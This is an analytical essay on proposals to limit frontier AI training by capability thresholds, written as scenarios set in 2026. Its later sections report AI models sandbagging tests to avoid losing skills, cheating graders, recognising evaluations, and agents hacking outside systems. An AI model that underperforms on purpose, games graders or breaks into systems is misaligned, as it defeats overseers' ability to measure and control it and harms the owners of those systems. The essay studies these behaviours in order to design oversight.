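OpenAI's post of 30 November, written by Altman and Brockman, proposes that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a developer be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

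The limit relative to people goes further than requiring good safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. So OpenAI could in principle accept a limit on a system in which nobody had found a fault, while Amodei's fifth principle would allow that system. But Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Altman wrote in September that "pacing" does not mean "stopping".

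OpenAI's principle is clearer than Amodei's rule on testing about who has to prove what. Under Amodei's rule, a regulator could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, so the regulator would presumably have to find the risk. Under OpenAI's principle, the developer has to show that it is safe to go on. A regulator who is unsure would therefore approve the training under Amodei's rule and refuse it under OpenAI's. Altman told the UN Security Council much the same in September, saying that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

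This difference has no effect without an enforcer, though. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Neither news account gives a date by which companies should agree. Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

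Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". The risk of falling behind is a good reason for shared rules, but it also gives a company a reason to prefer rules loose enough for it to meet.

Some of the pressure came from the companies' own staff. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei used for his first essay two months later. Constantin lists the letter among the earlier calls that OpenAI's proposal builds on. A slowdown would cost their employers money, so the signatories' support is somewhat better evidence of sincere worry than a chief executive's essay, but it does not show that anyone knows how to slow down.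 The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows no good way to set one, as thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism*.

### Whether anyone could judge the safeguards

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, published a more basic objection on the same day as Amodei's essay. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. Approving models case by case would therefore produce "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", according to Common Dreams, in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. On this view, a conditional limit could be worse than no rule, because approval would reassure people who would otherwise object.

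A strictly enforced limit would stop the training in that case, so the objection is about what a regulator would do under pressure. To refuse, officials would have to halt a company worth around a trillion dollars because of a danger that nobody can demonstrate. Most would find it easier to accept a report that looks thorough and approve the training.

Amodei and OpenAI offer partial answers. Embedded evaluators can see whether the company's containment works without predicting how a model will behave years from now, and poor containment is what went wrong in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's first threshold also concerns the present, since it depends on whether people can monitor the model at all. Both would help with visibly dangerous models, but much less with a model that behaves well because it recognises that people are watching.

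Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but does not know how to specify one that a company could not game, and he includes Anthropic among the companies that might. He also says that the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also at the AI Futures Project, propose a rule that does not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift computing power from research that makes models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research. The auditor would still have to decide which research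 counts as capabilities research, but that is easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI research by AI systems accelerates sharply, by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

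## The case against limits on training

Some opponents of limits on training reject any rule that would hold back more capable models, even one that every country accepted. Others object only to a limit that the United States imposes on itself while China continues training more capable models. The two groups are easy to confuse because both attack the Sanders–Casar bill, often in the same words. They rely on four main arguments, which are less consistent with one another than one might expect.

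### What a halt would cost

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement on the day sponsors announced the bill (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said the benefits are already tangible, while many of the direst risks "remain speculative".

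About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than 0.075 percentage points. Castro's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is tiny or a delay would barely reduce it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also oppose limits on training, reject calculations of this kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

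The argument also holds only if the benefits come from training stronger general models. Most models built specially for biology use far less computation than the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, and Roll Call reported that Casar himself expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. But general models had striking results in mathematics in late 2026. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claimed to solve 377 open questions, according to Mint's opinion piece *Data-centre slowdown*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified, while thezvi's *AI #196* treated it as settled a few days later. If such models turn out to be as strong in biology, a halt would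 mean giving up large benefits.

Patients and workers may not feel the benefits of more capable models soon. A drug still has to go through trials on people, however quickly a model designs it. The Mint piece describes mainstream businesses as slow to adopt AI and the capabilities they can use as still modest. If hospitals and companies need years to absorb the models they already have, a pause of a year or two in training would do them little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do need years. That view is used to argue against limits, but it also weakens the argument that limits would delay AI's benefits.

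Castro wants safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside development, with more support from Congress. Developers were already doing all three when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that another OpenAI agent hacked a website of Australia's public health insurer in June and reached non-public files. It is fair to call human extinction "speculative", but agents have already broken into other people's systems. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, yet he calls its existential risk "a made-up risk". In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he compared it to the risk that aliens might land tomorrow. The comparison is imperfect because several large companies are trying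 to build the kind of AI that people worry about.

### The race with China

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He had just announced that his government would call all AI "super intelligence", so he probably did not mean the systems that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. He also said that whoever wins at AI wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’,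 China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

Castro argues that China will not stop just because the United States does, so an American ban would give up the lead without reducing the danger. That conclusion depends on how China would respond and on how much the lead matters.

The American lead was about seven months in early 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes it partly to export controls on chips. The Trump administration had just loosened those controls, which the same analysis estimates could advance China's AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. An administration that considered the lead vital would have had good reason to keep the controls, whatever it thought about limits on training.

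A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI soon starts to improve itself so fast that nobody can catch up. The Mint piece casts doubt on this, suggesting that a leader might be ahead for only a month or two before competitors copied or overtook it. If progress did run away, the winner's system would change faster than its developers could study it. Rapid self-improvement would therefore make the race matter more and also make loss of control more likely. People who expect slower progress have less reason to worry about either.

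Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries also compete over the long run for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages risk well could then come out ahead of one that merely trains stronger models.

The race with China, like Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, is an argument only against a limit that China does not share. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the worry about superintelligence but did not endorse the bill, takes roughly this view. Three weeks before the bill was introduced, the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, Roll Call reported. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on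 basic inspections and safety standards.

Trump goes further than they do, rejecting international control as well as domestic limits. His comparison with climate change suggests that he thinks the danger is invented and so sees no need for a treaty against it. But his administration does not oppose every rule. In August he said that he wanted regulation that would not "stifle" the industry, according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants the government to keep the ability to intervene, as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports. In practice the administration has relied on voluntary commitments, including an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

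### Who gets the licence and who grants it

A training licence costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. If the audits, security and paperwork for one training run cost 20 million dollars, they add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar run and 40% to the cost of a 50-million-dollar run. A large company can pay that, but a smaller rival may give up, so the rule protects the companies already ahead.

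Narayanan and Kapoor think that letting only a few companies build powerful models would itself be dangerous. Thousands of products would depend on the same models, so a single flaw would affect them all. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would suffer too, because only the licensed companies' own staff would have deep access to the best models.

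All of this counts mainly against a conditional limit. An outright ban would stop the leading companies first, because nobody else is close to the threshold. But the temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apparently let existing models stay on sale, which would shield OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from newcomers while it lasted.

The argument that licences would protect incumbents is weaker because very few companies can afford a frontier training run even without them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly of a transfer of power from government to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", a shift that no licensing system had caused. Rules that apply only at the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would also exempt small developers until they reached it.

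Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules because the rules would suit them. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, on the ground that it might help competitors. The report came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions, but a regulator using such reports would be relying on evidence selected by the company it regulates.

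An agency that can stop any training run could stop one for political reasons. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control. The paper also describes the government's earlier attempts to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

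Some opponents of training limits doubt that controls on AI would stay narrow, because as training gets cheaper, the government would have to restrict more and more people to achieve the same effect. They ask advocates to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model, forbid the publication of weights, or limit researchers' movement between countries. That request seems fair, and the Sanders–Casar bill only partly meets it, since the new department could adjust its threshold every year.

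Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful models, including published weights, instead of limits on training. They also prefer several regulators to one. They admit that this would make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever existed.

### Whether the danger arises in training or in use

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that AI does good and harm mainly when people put it to use. They compare it to electricity. Factories had electric power for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Companies likewise have to turn AI models into products, and people have to fit those products into their routines. At each stage someone can notice that the AI misbehaves. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone trusted it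 with a factory.

A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so spam filters and browser protections work better against misuse than limits on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, including training licences. They prefer resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

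This argument counts against limits on training only if serious harm does not occur before a company puts a model into use. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company that runs an agent is already using it, and that better-defended targets would have kept the agents out. But if running an agent counts as use, events inside the company are a proper subject for regulation, which is much of what Amodei wants. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger of this sort that no outside customer would notice. AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

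Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Unlike observing an asteroid, studying AI may increase the risk, because the most informative observations may require someone to train a more capable system first.

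Critics of nonproliferation object on practical grounds that it gains little time, because published models trail the best private ones by only a few months. This is a strong argument against restricting access to existing models, but a weaker one against halting frontier training, because followers catch up partly by copying what the leaders have shown to work.

In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying people to report software flaws, using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In late November thezvi noted that the United States now had a national policy on nucleic acid screening. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move in early December to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. thezvi took the cryptographic advances behind the warning as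 a sign that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for. The episode supports the case for resilience but also shows its weakness, because the warning came suddenly and replacing encryption across the economy takes years. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, so their alternative needs a competence that, by their own account, the US government lacks.

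### The limit that some opponents accept

Narayanan has since qualified the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he said it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. In a September Substack note, he wrote that people can stay in control if enough of them remain involved in the research, even if AI does most of the individual tasks. He thinks a closed loop without them could end that control, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds, harm thresholds or superintelligence.

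Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI and will hold back fields such as biomedicine. But he supports laws worldwide to keep people in actual control of how companies develop new models. Such laws would apply well before a model's release, though they would limit how companies conduct research, not how capable their models may become.

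Narayanan does not expect a sudden jump even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people would still do the work that is hard to specify. Others think AI research is being automated faster than that. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Ball reports that sceptics answer that the company's spending on computing power is growing even faster. A rule against fully automating AI research would need a way to settle such disputes, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research the leading companies have automated.

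## Whether a capability threshold can be defined and measured

Any limit on training needs a trigger that a developer or inspector can measure before the run, or at least during it. People mostly learn what a model can do only after months of using it, so the trigger will be a proxy for capability. The main candidates are the amount of computation, test scores at intervals during training, the share of AI research done by AI, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and perplexity.

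A limit would also give a developer close to it a reason to want low test scores. Companies usually want high scores, so test writers guard against inflated ones, mainly by keeping the questions secret. Secrecy doesn't stop a company from getting a low score by not trying hard to bring out what its model can do.

### Training compute

Compute is the earliest trigger available, but a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. How long it stays useful depends on how fast that number falls.

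The best-known estimate of that fall is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI. The paper uses more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computation models of different years needed to predict text equally well. The amount halved about every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year. The 95% interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

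That estimate ends in 2023, and the fall may be faster now that AI helps with the research. If that help doubled the speed of gains in training efficiency, as METR's finding about Anthropic's models might suggest, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration. A sixfold fall is therefore a reasonable guess for a faster case.

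Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If a legislature set its limit at 10^26 operations to keep this capability out of reach, a company could achieve it two years later with a ninth of the permitted compute if the amount needed falls threefold a year, or a thirty-sixth if it falls sixfold. Even the Sanders–Casar bill's lower limit of 10^25 would stop blocking the capability after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

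The bill's yearly adjustment would keep blocking the same capability only if the new department cut the limit by two thirds or five sixths each year, and the department would learn the right rate only in hindsight. After three years of five-sixths cuts, the limit would be 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could reach that total in under six days, so the department would have to police many fairly ordinary computer clusters instead of a handful of companies.

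Developers can also gain capability without adding to the training compute count. They can train a model on text written by a stronger model, which passes on some of its ability at low cost. They can start from weights that someone else has published, or let the finished model reason for longer before answering, which uses computation after training. A careful law could count some of this, but each addition would need its own definition. I would not expect a compute threshold to hold back a particular capability for long, though it may still be a good way to decide which training runs to examine more closely. The EU's threshold works roughly like that, since developers who cross it take on extra duties but do not have to stop.

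### Tests at checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one. Companies already use thresholds based on tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI intends these thresholds to be measurable and uses them to identify when a model could cause severe harm.

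Capability tests measure danger more directly than a count of training operations does, but a model can cross the threshold between tests. Tests in the middle of pretraining also understate what the finished model will be able to do, because a model at that stage is poor at following instructions. Testers have to either train a copy a little further before testing it or extrapolate.

Tests also go out of date quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, with models scoring close to the maximum. A law that named a score on a particular test would need rewriting every year or two.

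The harder problem is that a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its context (the information it has in view). ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that players must work out for themselves. People solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. A rule that halted training at a score of 80% would have stopped Astra's training only if the tester had picked the second harness.

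The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models, which makes sense because every model then gets the same help. For a safety rule, a regulator has more reason to use the higher figure, because anyone who wanted to do harm would use the best harness available. But people keep improving harnesses after training ends, so even the best score at the time of testing is only a lower bound on what the model will eventually be able to do. The regulator would therefore have to set the threshold below the level it feared, though it is unclear how far below. The gap between the two figures here was 37 points, but it may be unusually large because these environments depend so much on remembering earlier moves.

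### Share of AI research automated

This trigger targets recursive self-improvement. Companies have begun to publish figures that could be used to measure it. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the work that researchers delegated.

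The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI does its part ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes 1.8 times as fast if AI does half of the work, 3.6 times as fast at 80%, and 5.3 times as fast at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% adds about as much speed as going from 50% to 80%, so a limit on the share would have to be very precise at high shares, where precision is hardest to get.

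One could set the limit on the speed-up instead, as OpenAI does. Its "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes producing new generations of models five times faster than usual for several months. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold would trigger far too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The arithmetic is roughly right, since six months at five times the usual speed would produce 30 months of ordinary progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement or say how many months "several" is, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators.

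Under both versions, a company finds out how much research a model can do by putting it to work, so the measurement comes after training and could only stop the next run. The company would also decide what counts as research and as human involvement. If a researcher approves a plan that an AI wrote, in an experiment that an AI ran, a company with a motive to do so could record the work as human-led. The essay proposes dropping the measure and halting development when an independent body finds that a model can complete tasks that take a person two months.

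### Length of task completed

The proposal relies on METR's time horizon measure. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and determines how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the length, because the horizon at 80% reliability is several times shorter than at 50%.

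A time horizon means something to people who know nothing about AI, which is an advantage in a law. But in June 2026 METR reported three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by getting the grader to register a success without doing the task properly. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

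A rule that halted training at 40 hours would therefore have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol according to two of the three figures, but not the third. The two-month proposal would set the threshold at about 330 hours, taking a month as 167 working hours. Depending on the figure used, GPT-5.6 Sol was either at a thirtieth of that threshold or possibly past it.

It isn't obvious whether cheating should be scored as failure or success. Scoring it as failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it never did. Under a safety rule, scoring it as failure would perversely give developers more room to continue when their models cheat more, because those models would have shorter measured horizons. I think the rule would have to treat frequent cheating as a separate reason to halt.

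The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. If horizons double about every four months, which is roughly what Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026, that gap amounts to a year and a half of progress. Some of the uncertainty is unrelated to cheating. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 40-hour threshold is beyond what the test can currently measure. Longer tasks would help but take a lot of work to make. Timing three people on one 330-hour task takes about a thousand hours, or half a working year, and a benchmark needs dozens of tasks.

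### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Reuters pointed out that the proposal does not say how to measure the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

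A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. The perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2, which is equivalent to an average uncertainty of 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.79 and a perplexity of 2.2. OpenAI reports the average negative logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss, and lower is better.

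GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the 2026 model 47%.

Pachocki uses perplexity mainly because he thinks most new abilities come from pretraining, and that later stages largely bring out what is already there. If so, perplexity should stay informative when particular tests saturate, and it works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. He also worries that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up.

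Loss is also available early, since a developer can read it throughout pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Amodei had welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

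Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four limits as a measure. Developers use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity at all. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable.

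For a ban, the most serious problem is that the measure leaves out the later stages of training. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit set just below GPT-5.2's score would apparently have stopped GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but allowed GPT-5.2, a far better agent, that December. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants it used alongside other evaluations, but those evaluations have the same problems as other tests.

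Where to set successive limits depends partly on the floor, which is unknown. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.40, the same step removes less than a quarter. Reductions of the same size in the score could therefore bring very different gains in capability.

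Comparing models from different companies looks easier to fix. It is difficult partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so a limit at 0.9 would stop only one of them. Dividing by bytes instead gives both the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, suggests this for the future. Meanwhile, Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set, splitting the text the same way, and got 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

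That test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the scores, as Infocom notes. But Microsoft's result shows that a company can share its test set, presumably with an inspector too. The inspector would also need to run the model, because a developer under a limit could report a weaker checkpoint. A less obvious way to evade the limit would be to train on less code, which would worsen the model's score on a test made of code even if its general ability did not decline. Or the company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning, which looks legal under such a rule.

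### Models that recognise tests

Every trigger that depends on a model's behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues checked part of this assumption by asking models which of a thousand transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of evaluation and training as they get better at predicting text.

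A model that recognises a test undermines the result only if it then behaves differently. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024) tested whether models would do so when given a reason. Before an arithmetic test, models came across a document saying that their developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately got answers wrong. The document made the incentive unusually plain, and models outside the experiment may not act on such an incentive. But a legal threshold would create much the same incentive, and models are trained on public text, which would include the law.

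Some triggers are more exposed than others to a model holding back. The number of operations does not depend on the model's behaviour. Perplexity is fairly safe if the inspector measures it straight after pretraining, when the model has had little training towards goals of its own and the score comes from probabilities on ordinary text. The share of research automated is measured from real work, where holding back would also make the model less useful to its developer. Checkpoint tests and task lengths are the most exposed, and they are also the most informative about dangerous abilities.

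If a model may be hiding its abilities, testers can partly counter this by training it on the test tasks before scoring it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability. The method is less useful where nobody can supply good demonstrations, as with tasks beyond human ability, and a model that chose to hide its abilities might resist it better than one trained to respond to a password.

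### What would show that a threshold can work

Researchers could test a proposed trigger at little expense by applying it to the models of 2023 to 2026 and checking whether it would have fired in a sensible order and early enough. Perplexity alone seems to fail this test because of GPT-4.5. It might work better to start an inspection at a compute threshold, then measure perplexity during pretraining and run tests after each round of reinforcement learning. The companies already hold most of the data needed to check this.

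Two teams measuring the same model independently would also have to get results that differ by less than the usual gap between one model and the next. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by far more than that, but much of the disagreement comes from a single scoring choice that a rule could settle in advance. Another team could then spend a few months trying to raise a model that had tested below the threshold above it, using better harnesses and further training. If the team kept succeeding, the threshold would need a wider margin, and its results would show how wide. Developers could also include models trained to hide an ability among those submitted for testing, to see how often inspectors caught them.

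Even if all this succeeded, officials might not be able to judge the safeguards once a trigger was met, and Westover and Sheffield doubt that they could. Showing that the line is in the right place would also require predicting which capabilities appear at which score, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had done so. Before a model reaches 0.70, OpenAI and its critics could each write down what they expect it to be able and unable to do. If nobody can predict this better than chance, 0.70 might still be a sensible place to stop and look, but it would not be a capability threshold.

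## Whether companies will stop themselves

Until a law applies, a capability threshold has an effect only if developers choose to stop training when they reach it. By early 2025, four leading developers had published policies on when they would stop. In 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had to decide whether to follow theirs.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, which committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Scaling means training more capable models, so the promise covered training as well as release.

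The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains them using biological weapons as an example. A level 2 model can give instructions, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic built a level 3 model without the required protections, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

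In February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Although he was closing a large funding round, he ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Safety staff could therefore delay a release at an awkward moment, but the episode did not test the promise about training.

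The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. At "Critical", OpenAI says it will "halt further development", including training, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

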